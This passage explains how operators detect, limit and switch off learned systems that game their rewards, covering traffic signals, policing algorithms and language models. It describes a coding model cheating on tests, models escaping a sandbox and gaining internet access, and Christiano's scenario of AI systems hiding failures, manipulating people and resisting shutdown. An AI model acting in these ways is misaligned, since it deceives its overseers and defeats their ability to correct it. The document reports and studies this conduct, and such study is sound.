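A limit on permitted actions works without anyone watching. The usual method removes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the others. Suppose a policy holds the green with probability 0.90, serves the side street with probability 0.06 and sets all the lights to flashing amber with probability 0.04. Banning it from holding the green raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, so flashing amber, which engineers had rarely seen in use, becomes ten times as likely. Specifying which action replaces a forbidden one avoids this. A learner can also settle on the most extreme behaviour the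 limit allows, as the experimental cars on Interstate 24 did when they kept the largest gap the rules permitted.

Engineers can apply a similar limit inside a large language model while it is running. Meek and colleagues, whose monitor scores how far a coding model's internal numbers point towards cheating, also used that score to intervene. When the score *p* passes a threshold τ, the program subtracts the excess along the cheating direction *u*:

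$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\,u$$

With a threshold of 2, a score of 5 drops to 2 and a score of 1 stays at 1, so most of the model's reasoning is unaffected. A less selective method adds the same amount of a chosen direction at every step.

Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of tasks with faulty tests and solved 75% of the ordinary versions. Capping the score cut cheating to 3% or less with no significant loss of ability. The blunter method, which used a direction found by optimisation, cut cheating to zero, and the model solved 82% of the ordinary versions. But a page of written instructions against cheating cut the rate to 2%, so steering had only a small advantage in this test. Meek and colleagues argue that instructions are more fragile because long tasks and hostile prompts can weaken them.

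The same directions reduced cheating in tasks outside coding after the thresholds were adjusted. They may affect other behaviour too, since pushing the model towards cheating while it wrote short stories made the characters lie more often. Results from one large language model are weak evidence about the much smaller networks that control traffic.

### Freezing and rolling back

Freezing a live learner turns it into a fixed policy. Its behaviour stops getting worse, and engineers can test one version for long enough to measure its effects, but it also stops adapting to changes on the road.

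A rollback removes the faulty behaviour if the operator has kept a version worth restoring, as OpenAI had when ChatGPT became too flattering. An old policy may also need the sensor settings and safety guards it originally ran with, so the operator has to save those too. Drivers who changed their routes because of the faulty policy may not change back at once, so the restored policy may face traffic that nobody tested it on.

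If the learner resumes updating with the same reward after a rollback, it can learn the same faulty behaviour again. This may happen faster if data from the faulty period stays in the training set. The learner should therefore stay frozen after a rollback until the reward has changed.

### Adding a limit to the reward

When engineers know what unwanted behaviour the reward ignores, they can add a penalty for it, as Cursor did when it began to count Composer's broken commands as failures. The right size for the penalty is hard to choose. With a *constrained objective*, engineers instead set a limit on the behaviour, and the penalty adjusts during training until the learner meets that limit.

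Suppose drivers on a side street sometimes wait four minutes, and the city decides that nobody should wait more than 90 seconds. If *D* is a policy's average delay and *W* is the longest wait of the day, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; D(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(W(\pi) - 90\big)$$

where λ, the *penalty multiplier*, is the price of each second over the limit. The system raises the price after a day with a breach and lowers it otherwise:

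$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + 0.0002\,(W - 90)\big)$$

The table gives three possible policies and their scores at different prices. The lowest score wins.

| Policy | Average delay | Longest wait | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.03 | Score at λ = 0.078 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long main-road greens | 20 s | 240 s | 20.0 | 24.5 | 31.7 |
| Medium greens | 23 s | 120 s | 23.0 | 23.9 | 25.3 |
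| Short greens | 26 s | 80 s | 26.0 | 25.7 | 25.2 |

On the first day the penalty weight is zero and the learner uses long greens. The breach of 150 seconds raises the weight to 0.03, which makes medium greens the best choice. The weight then rises by 0.006 a day and reaches 0.078 after day nine, when short greens become the best choice. This assumes the learner finds the best policy every day, and a real learner would need longer.

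The longest wait still exceeds the limit on some days. Short greens keep it 10 seconds below the limit, so the penalty on waiting slowly falls until the learner switches back to medium greens, which it ends up using one day in every four. The longest wait then averages exactly 90 seconds, but it reaches 120 seconds on the days with medium greens. The city could freeze the policy on short greens, or add a fixed rule that gives the side street a green before anyone has waited 90 seconds.

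Meta's system against scraping works similarly. In both cases, the limit protects only what the operator measures. For example, if creeping forward resets a car's waiting time, the learner can meet the limit by making cars creep forward.

### Stopping training early

A penalty needs a known harm. Karwowski and colleagues offer a method for operators who suspect that the proxy is wrong but don't know how. The operator has to supply only the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, in the geometric picture where each policy is a point and each reward is a direction. Training stops at the first step for which

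$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

Here *J* is the return on the proxy and η is the policy's point, so the left side is the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour. The largest possible gain per unit is ‖*R*‖, the length of the proxy's direction. At an angle of 30 degrees, training stops when the gain per unit falls below half that maximum.

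For the council that counts only its pothole crews, putting an idle crew on potholes changes one number by 1 and raises the metric by 1, a gain of 1 per unit of distance. Once six crews are on potholes and four are on drains, the council can raise the metric only by moving a crew from drains to potholes. That changes two numbers by 1, a distance of √2, so the gain per unit drops to 0.71. The angle between the metric and the true value is then about 51 degrees. A council that knew this would stop there, with a value of 4.45, because 0.71 is below the sine of the angle, 0.78. A council that believed the angle was at most 30 degrees, which has a sine of 0.5, would carry on and end with a value of 3.16.

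Up to the stopping point, no possible true reward within an angle θ of the proxy falls at any step. If the gain per unit also keeps shrinking during training, as it usually should, the chosen policy has the best worst case of any policy reached along the way. But if the true angle is larger than θ, these guarantees don't cover the actual true reward, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

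In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops optimisation as soon as a single candidate for the true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. The loss tends to be smaller when the proxy is close to the true reward. The method suits a service where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

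Estimating the angle may be the larger problem. In a comment on Karwowski and colleagues' online summary, one reader objected that real proxies break down completely in some situations, rather than being slightly wrong everywhere. A member of the team replied that two rewards can look close under ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by the paper's measure, and that many of the necessary numbers are hard to approximate. A city could therefore have years of records in which speed and good service rise together, and still choose too small an angle.

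### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's method, *ORPO*, lets training continue but charges the learner for departing from a trusted policy:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

μ is how often a policy takes each action in each state, and χ² is the sum of the squared differences between the two policies' frequencies, each divided by the trusted policy's frequency. A change is therefore penalised more heavily when it involves actions the trusted policy rarely takes. If the trusted policy holds cars on a ramp 1% of the time and the new one does so 20% of the time, the square root of χ² is 1.91. For an equal rise from 40% to 59%, it is only 0.39.

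The weight λ is larger when *r*, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, is weaker. However, the penalty also applies to improvements, so a poor trusted policy will limit how much the new one can improve.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For each policy, they calculate which of these rewards would make it look worst, and then they choose the policy whose worst case is best. With rewards scaled so that the trusted policy averages 0, the problem reduces to

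$$\max_\pi\; r P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

where *P* is the policy's average proxy reward. Suppose a policy has a *P* of 2 and a χ² of 5. If *r* is 0.9, the worst case is 1.8 − 0.44 = 1.36, so the policy is sure to beat the trusted one. If *r* is 0.3, the worst case is 0.6 − 0.95 = −0.35, and the same policy might do harm. This assumes that it never enters a situation the trusted policy avoided, because a correlation measured elsewhere says nothing about the reward there.

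Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations including Pan and colleagues' traffic environment, where average speed was the proxy for commute time. One variant, linear max–min, is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The trusted policy scores 0 in every column.

| Training method | True reward | Worst case, any reward | Worst case, weighted sums |
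|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.9 | −19,600 | −0.69 |
| Max–min | 12.7 | −268 | −0.06 |
| Linear max–min | 16.5 | −11,900 | 0.20 |

Max–min training lost a quarter of ORPO's improvement on the true reward but had a far better worst case. The huge negative worst-case scores come from hypothetical rewards that treat a few rare situations as disasters, so they are not forecasts. The linear variant lost almost nothing on the true reward. It also identifies the features that leave a policy most exposed, and in the traffic simulation the top feature was the gap between cars. An engineer could use that to decide what to measure next.

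In the epidemic simulation, ORPO's policy scored −1.0 on the true reward, which was worse than the trusted policy. Max–min scored 1.3 and the linear variant scored 3.7.

The results depend heavily on the assumed correlation, *r*. In traffic, max–min training beat the trusted policy on the true reward when Liu and colleagues set *r* to 0.3 or 0.4, but did worse at 0.1, 0.2 and every setting from 0.5 to 0.8. They choose the setting with the best worst-case score, which here was 0.3. An operator can calculate that score without knowing the true reward. ORPO was less sensitive to *r* and beat the trusted policy at six of the same eight settings.

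### Retraining and repairing the measurement

A fixed policy needs retraining before a new reward has any effect. The most convenient data are the faulty policy's logs, but they record only what that policy did. If a traffic-signal policy never gave the side street a green light in the morning rush, its logs contain no evidence of what a green light would do then, and changing the reward doesn't add that evidence. The operator can collect new data by running a trusted policy with small random variations in the signal timings.

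Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from the logs is also likely to bias a learner. Suppose a policy causes an average delay of 60 seconds on 30 evenings, and would cause an average of 180 seconds on 10 others if officers did not take over. Its true average is 90 seconds, but without the interrupted evenings the logs show 60, which makes the policy look better than it is.

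Sometimes the problem is the metric itself. The town that rewarded its learner for fewer reports of street faults could instead reward it for fewer faults found by inspectors on randomly chosen streets, a number that a longer telephone menu can't reduce.

The better metric takes a long time to show an improvement. Inspectors covering 5% of the streets will find about five faults a week if repairs stay slow and four if repairs speed up, but chance alone will move the weekly count by about two. Confirming the improvement to the same standard as the 30-day test of added traffic delay would take about 65 weeks. Covering 20% of the streets would cut this to about 16 weeks but cost four times as much. The town should also keep recording telephone reports for a while so that it can compare the new figures with the old ones.

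### Checking that the repair worked

A repaired policy will usually score well on its new reward because engineers trained it to. Once the reward includes the longest vehicle wait, that metric can no longer serve as an independent check. The city needs an outcome metric that isn't in the new reward, such as the time pedestrians take to cross, measured by observers at randomly chosen hours.

The policy can then return to service in stages. At first it receives live data without controlling anything, as the Nashville speed limits did, while engineers compare its choices with the trusted policy's. This can reveal strange decisions but not their effects on traffic. Next it might run five junctions with staff present, then 20, then the rest, while similar junctions stay on the trusted policy for comparison. Engineers should also recreate the conditions of the original failure, since an ordinary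 week may not include them.

The city should fix the length of each stage in advance, using the same calculation as for random checks. If no pedestrian waits more than two minutes during 300 independent hours of observation, the city can be 95% confident that such waits occur in fewer than about 1% of hours. Observers at five junctions for 12 hours a day would complete 300 hours in five days.

The outside metric becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each faulty repair has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and engineers keep revising the reward until one passes, there is a 40% chance that a faulty repair will pass within ten attempts. Keeping a second outcome metric for a single final test guards against this, as long as the engineers don't see its results until they have finished making changes.

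## Who can have a system switched off, and when does it happen?

An operator can switch off its own learner at any time, and a supplier can end a system's use by withdrawing the product. Anyone else has to persuade the operator to act or find a body that can force it to, such as a regulator, a court or a city council.

Public services have run too few reinforcement learners for anyone to compare how their use ended. The best evidence comes from other automated systems that governments have dropped.

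### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports 61 cases of automated systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned: 33 in North America, 21 in Europe and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, found the cases by asking experts in several countries for examples and searching news reports and official documents, mostly during 2020. Of the 61 cases, 32 concerned policing and law, and 12 concerned fraud in welfare and benefits. Most of the systems were not reinforcement learners.

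Of the 61 cases, 31 involved systems already in use, 9 ended after a pilot and 3 ended during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, 17 involved critical or investigative media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge, so at least 4 involved both.

Across all 61 cases, Redden and colleagues recorded an average of 2.4 reasons per case.

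| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

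The most common reason for switching a system off is that officials think it doesn't work well. This reason is the least likely to stop a learner that hacks its reward, because officials who judge the learner by the proxy metric will think it works well.

The 19 legal action cases include nine in which city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning by local groups. Most of the lawsuits came from people the systems had harmed, or from unions and civil liberties organisations.

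The study can't show how well any of these pressures works, because it doesn't count the systems that stayed in use despite them. The 24 cancellations that followed press criticism would represent four in five criticised systems if journalists had criticised 30 in all, but only one in ten if they had criticised 240. The search also favoured cases that reached the news. An agency that quietly lets a contract lapse leaves little for researchers to find, and the English police force that dropped its child-exploitation models had no record of its reasons.

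Stopping a harmful system can take years, even when the harm is widely known. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched people's records and wrongly told thousands of them that they had been overpaid benefits, leaving them to prove that they owed nothing. If the system was judged by the value of the debts it raised, every false debt would have counted as a success. It ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

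The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of PRECOBS, a crime-forecasting system, while it was still trying the software out. The review informed the state's decision not to adopt it.

### What makes an organisation give up a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 campaigns against algorithms, including 16 where the algorithm was still in use. It counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one organisation had dropped it, so PredPol counts as abandoned even though other US cities kept using it after Los Angeles stopped.

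The campaigns tended to go through similar stages. Someone discovered the system or a harm it caused, critics gathered evidence and publicised it, and the owner responded and eventually decided whether to repair or abandon the system. Afterwards, some owners had to deal with the system's past decisions. Campaigns often returned to an earlier stage, and some skipped one.

Consumer products were switched off sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Pittsburgh, for example, experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public found out. Drivers at a junction where a learned policy sets the green times are in a similar position, since nothing at the roadside indicates this.

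Publicity often sped up shutdowns. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. Two weeks later the department decided to stop using the tool. A US senator had asked the department about racial bias immediately after the story, so the effect of the coverage is hard to separate from that of his questions.

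Advance notice gives critics time to find problems before a system does harm. Missouri officials made public their plan for an algorithm to allocate home care, and legal aid organisations and researchers then worked with nurses to estimate how it would affect 1,200 patients. A city could likewise publish a traffic policy and its simulator before installing the policy, so that residents could check the predicted waits on their own streets.

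Owners chose to shut down most of the abandoned systems. Going to court took much longer, often several years, and cost more. In Idaho, lawyers spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, about a year of full-time work for one lawyer, to secure a settlement for people whose home care an algorithm had cut. People who lose a minute a day at a traffic light would rarely find a lawyer to do that much work.

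Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly because there was plenty of public information about them, which probably makes publicity look more important than it is. They acknowledge that organisations may have had unpublished reasons, such as financial ones.

A developer that controls its own system can stop quickly, as OpenAI did in 2026 while using reinforcement learning to train language models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The largest paused run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training of its most capable models after one used a configuration error to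 gain limited internet access. OpenAI promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The company said training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year and said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that in November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and said no incident had prompted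 the delay.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators force a system out of use. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A city that buys a traffic controller is a deployer, and one that builds its own can be both provider and deployer.

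| Step | Who acts | What they must do | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | 72 |
| Human stop | Provider and deployer | Build in a way to halt the system in a safe state, have trained people oversee it, and suspend its use if it poses a risk | 14, 26 |
| Incident report | Provider | Tell the national regulator about a serious incident | 73 |
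| Corrective action | Provider | Investigate the incident, and repair, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | 20, 73 |
| Withdrawal | Regulator | Take appropriate measures, which can include ordering the system off the market | 73, 79 |

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, a provider normally has to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The regulator then has seven days to act, so in an ordinary case up to 22 days could pass between the provider becoming aware of the incident and the regulator responding.

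The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system to help regulators spot harmful patterns. The reports may work poorly for harms that build up slowly. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's guide to this part of the Act, lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Making 3,000 pedestrians a day each wait 20 seconds longer doesn't fall into any of these categories. A crime forecast that led to discriminatory policing would be more likely to qualify, as a breach of fundamental rights.

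The deadlines for reporting an incident also start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it, so they don't limit how long a harm can go unnoticed. The duty to monitor is meant to cover that gap, and how well it does so will depend on whether providers measure anything besides the reward.

While investigating an incident, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This rule is particularly hard to follow when the system is still learning, because each update could be such an alteration. The operator should therefore freeze the learner and save a complete copy before rolling it back, or the evidence may be lost.

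Whether a traffic controller counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, because the Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the management of road traffic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient don't have one. In Europe, learned speed limits like Nashville's would probably count because their purpose is to prevent crashes. A signal controller sold only to shorten queues, which has a narrower reward, might not count and so could face fewer duties, unless regulators decided that a malfunction would endanger people.

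The 2026 amendment also delayed most of the chain because, according to the European Union, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for the listed high-risk uses, which include law enforcement and critical infrastructure according to National Law Review, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts now start on 2 August 2028. Incident reporting applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is probably delayed too.

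According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as their deadline. A city that installs a high-risk traffic controller in 2026 could therefore run it for about four years before these duties apply.

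Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, so PredPol's boxes would be legal. LASER's list of "chronic offenders" would be a harder case because its points came partly from arrests and other records. The Act permits tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

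Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national regulators gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the ban took effect, but a regulator can use these powers only once its government has set it up.

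### Federal rules and a court order in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

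The memorandum does not bind states or cities, which run most of the country's traffic signals and police forces. People harmed by state or city systems usually have to rely on older laws, many of them written without algorithms in mind.

Arkansas used an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care to give people on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. RUGS was not a reinforcement learner. Many people with chronic disabilities lost hours of care under it. One of them asked the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. Nobody at the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. The state abandoned RUGS three years later, after a court had ruled against it.

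Johnson and colleagues report that the state had to pay $460,000 to three people who had sued. Hundreds of others whose care the state had cut received no compensation. The algorithm's developer, interRAI, paid none of the settlement, so the case gave it little financial reason to change what it supplied elsewhere.

The ruling also left officials without a replacement. People still needed care, so the state had to devise a new process and train human assessors in a hurry. A court can find a system unlawful before anyone has planned how to run the service without it.

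### Why stopping needs a fallback

Johnson and colleagues found that chatbots are easier to abandon than systems that other work depends on. The US National Eating Disorder Association, for example, withdrew its chatbot without having to redesign a benefits system. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners limit how many other processes rely on an algorithm and budget for a back-up.

When a city halts a learner that controls traffic lights, it should switch to another controller that can run the junction. Many signal controllers contain separate hardware that makes the lights flash if two conflicting streams of traffic would otherwise get a green at the same time. This prevents an obvious danger, but traffic moves slowly through a busy junction when every driver has to stop and negotiate, so flashing lights are not an adequate fallback.

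The usual fallback is a fixed-time plan, which repeats the same sequence of green lights, often with separate timetables for the morning, afternoon and night. It needs neither a learned policy nor working vehicle sensors, so it can take over when either fails. But engineers set the green times from past traffic counts, so the plan can't adjust if traffic has changed since.

Suppose two one-lane roads meet at a junction. Each lane can release 1,800 vehicles an hour while its light is green, and the signals repeat every 80 seconds, of which 8 are lost in changeovers. The number of vehicles a road can send through in an hour is

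$$c = 1800 \times \frac{g}{80}$$

where *g* is its green time in seconds. In the rush hour, 900 vehicles an hour now arrive on the main road and 300 on the side street. The city's old timetable dates from a time when both roads were equally busy.

| Timetable | Main-road green | Side-street green | Main-road capacity | Side-street capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 36 s | 36 s | 810 per hour | 810 per hour |
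| Updated | 54 s | 18 s | 1,215 per hour | 405 per hour |

The updated timetable can handle the traffic on both roads. Under the old one, the main road receives 90 more vehicles an hour than it can release. After a two-hour rush, 180 vehicles are waiting, and the last driver in the queue needs more than 13 minutes to get through. Drivers will have lost about 180 vehicle-hours in that queue.

A learner that added 10 seconds to every trip through the junction would cause less than 7 vehicle-hours of delay over the same two hours. The city would therefore do better to leave the faulty learner running, perhaps with a limit on its worst behaviour, while engineers updated the timetable. Once the updated timetable was ready, the city could switch the learner off the same day. So how much harm justifies an immediate stop depends on the quality of the fallback as well as on the learner.

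Switching to the timetable also needs planning. The controller should finish the current green and give drivers the usual amber before the timetable starts. Neighbouring junctions may have to switch together, because under a timetable that suits one junction, traffic can reach the next just as the lights there turn red.

Police forecasts are easier to replace, since officers can go back to using crime maps made by analysts. Service continues without a break, but if the forecasts have already skewed the police records, the maps will be skewed too.

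A city can find out whether its fallback works by using it. Where junctions stay on a fixed timetable for comparison with the learner, engineers also have a reason to keep that timetable current. At other junctions, the city can run the fallback on a few ordinary weekdays each year. A test on a quiet Sunday would be less useful, because the old timetable in the example would easily cope with half the rush-hour traffic.

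## Could such failures become impossible to correct?

In most of the cases so far, people could change the system once they decided to. OpenAI restored the earlier version of ChatGPT in about a day, and Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol as soon as their chief ordered it. Some researchers argue that as learned systems take over more of government and the economy, a society could gradually lose this ability (lock-in) while its metrics still looked good.

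That argument claims that harm accumulates, that people don't notice it, and that they can't reverse it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. In Arkansas, people knew that an algorithm had cut their hours of home care, but the state took three years to drop it. In Los Angeles, the police programmes were simple to end, although nobody had established in more than seven years how much harm they did.

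### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is one of the best-known versions of the argument. It starts with the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Similarly, trial and error is better suited to reducing reported crime than to preventing crime.

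Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want, because it lets them search through far more ways of raising a measurable number. In his scenario, institutions then give more influence to systems that pursue proxies. For example, law enforcement at first lowers complaints and makes people say they feel safer, but eventually it gets these results by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating the public.

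For a while, people can correct failures by improving the proxies and banning the worst behaviour, as the engineers in earlier sections did. But as the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out repairs by reasoning and have to find those by trial and error too. That requires a metric for how good a repair is. A city might train a second system to fix its traffic learner and reward it for reducing the number of confirmed faults. The second system could then earn reward by making faults harder to confirm.

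In the final stage, many systems pursuing simple goals collectively resist any large repair. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a time. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. Nobody has to die in this scenario, but human intentions become only one of many influences on the future. The essay's second part describes a more violent danger, in which systems that seek influence for its own sake cause a sudden breakdown.

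Christiano said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that people couldn't undo such a change, because they would have nothing else to rely on and because the system could stop them. A city with an out-of-date traffic timetable already has a small version of the first problem, but none of the public services described so far uses a system that could stop people from correcting it.

The scenario assumes that nobody has learned how to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. It is also a story with few concrete details, so it can show how lock-in might happen but not how likely it is.

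### Would people notice in time?

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), the pseudonymous critic Grue_Slinky doubted that people would let such failures become impossible to correct. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best mix of quantities within set limits. He used it to plan his own diet, and the first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next result included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky argued that people usually treat new methods this way, trying them widely and soon noticing where they don't work.

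Readers who replied to the critique pointed out that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore. A deployed learner acts before anyone has reviewed its choice. One reader added that the scenario applies only when AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and that history offers little guidance about such a situation. Small errors are also harder to detect than large ones. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake, but the traffic operator in the earlier calculation needed two years to confirm a two-second delay.

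Grue_Slinky also saw no particular evidence of the scenario by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. People replied that AI still had very little economic impact, and that complaints about biased algorithms were an early sign, because fairness is hard to measure. The additional evidence since then doesn't clearly favour either side. ChatGPT's flattery and Composer's broken commands are cases of products drifting towards whatever their rewards measured, but both companies noticed and corrected the problem.

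The critique's remaining question was why to focus on the gap between what is easy and hard to measure, when machine learning has other weaknesses that could also distort progress. For example, it needs a lot of data, and a country's economic output provides at most a few hundred yearly figures. One reader replied that those weaknesses will probably fade as the technology improves, and that the tendency to do what people measure instead of what they mean is the most likely to remain. Pan and colleagues' simulations give this reply some support, since larger networks often hacked their rewards more harmfully.

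### Five mechanisms of lock-in

Even if people notice the harm, they might not be able to stop it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found Christiano's essay unclear on why they couldn't, and proposed five mechanisms. Collective action problems, regulatory capture and ambiguity would delay correction, while people's dependence on the systems and opposition from the systems could make the delay permanent.

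A *collective action problem* arises when each organisation gains from using a system that leaves all of them worse off if they all use it. Suppose ten delivery firms can each earn an extra £3 million a year from a routing system that causes £5 million of congestion, shared equally among the ten. A firm that adopts it gains £2.5 million whatever the others do, because it bears only £0.5 million of the congestion it causes. If all ten adopt it, each earns £3 million and bears £5 million of congestion, a net loss of £2 million.

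Competition of this kind affects companies more than cities, because a city that returns to its old traffic lights doesn't lose its junctions to a rival. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that even a company facing such competition can stop for a while, though its September pause lasted only 11 days.

Clarke's example is crime forecasting. A police department with a limited budget and a target for reported crime does better on its target by buying cheap software than by paying staff to think about bias, and a chief who objects risks their career. In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether this illustrates the problem. Shah argued that it isn't obvious the public would prefer biased people to a biased algorithm if the algorithm brought less crime and lower costs.

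Clarke accepted the point but replied that the choice should also consider whether it entrenches the algorithm or sets a precedent for later, more powerful ones. The mixed evidence on PredPol doesn't settle the disagreement, but PredPol is a poor example of entrenchment because Los Angeles dropped it.

*Regulatory capture* happens when people who profit from a system gain influence over the officials who are supposed to control it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when it faced new regulation. Judging by the known cancellations, suppliers to public services have rarely been able to save a system this way, but any system saved by lobbying would be missing from that evidence.

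The third mechanism is *ambiguity* about whether things are getting worse. A system's defenders can point to rising metrics, while its critics may have only a vague sense that something is wrong. This mechanism has the most support from real cases, including the conflicting claims about LASER and the different crash figures from Nashville. The ambiguity can end when someone finds a better measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the health programme.

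*Dependency* means that society can no longer function without the systems. Clarke compares this to electricity, which people would probably keep using even if research showed that it would make the distant future worse. People would also lose the skills to take over. If AI replaced most doctors, governments would save money by closing medical schools. Arkansas's hurried return to human assessment is evidence that ending even a much smaller dependency can be difficult, but not that ending one can become impossible.

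The last mechanism is *opposition* by the systems themselves. This opposition is passive when the systems raise their metrics so successfully that nobody sees a reason to intervene. They may also change what people want. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that recommenders push users towards extreme views because users with such views are easier to predict. That claim is hard to confirm, because platforms' experiments rarely detect any effect on polarisation.

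In the active form of this problem, systems resist being switched off because a shutdown would lower their scores. How far they could go depends on how general they are. Clarke imagines an AI police service that tries to minimise the complaints it has received by the end of each day. It might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to run a long campaign against complaining. A more general system could cut funding for research into replacements or distract its opponents with other issues. The title of a comment on a summary of the debate, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, indicates that Christiano's scenario concerns the more general kind of system.

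Today's traffic controllers are far less general than that, and OpenAI could still halt training after one of its models escaped its sandbox. Active opposition is therefore the mechanism with the least evidence from public services, although Shah considers opposition and dependency the main reasons to expect lock-in.

### What the historical precedents can show

Clarke also looked for the mechanisms in history. Competition, lobbying and disagreement delayed action on climate change, but people could still stop burning fossil fuels, and the damage became irreversible because of physics. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they couldn't easily go back because they had more people to feed and had probably lost some of the old skills.

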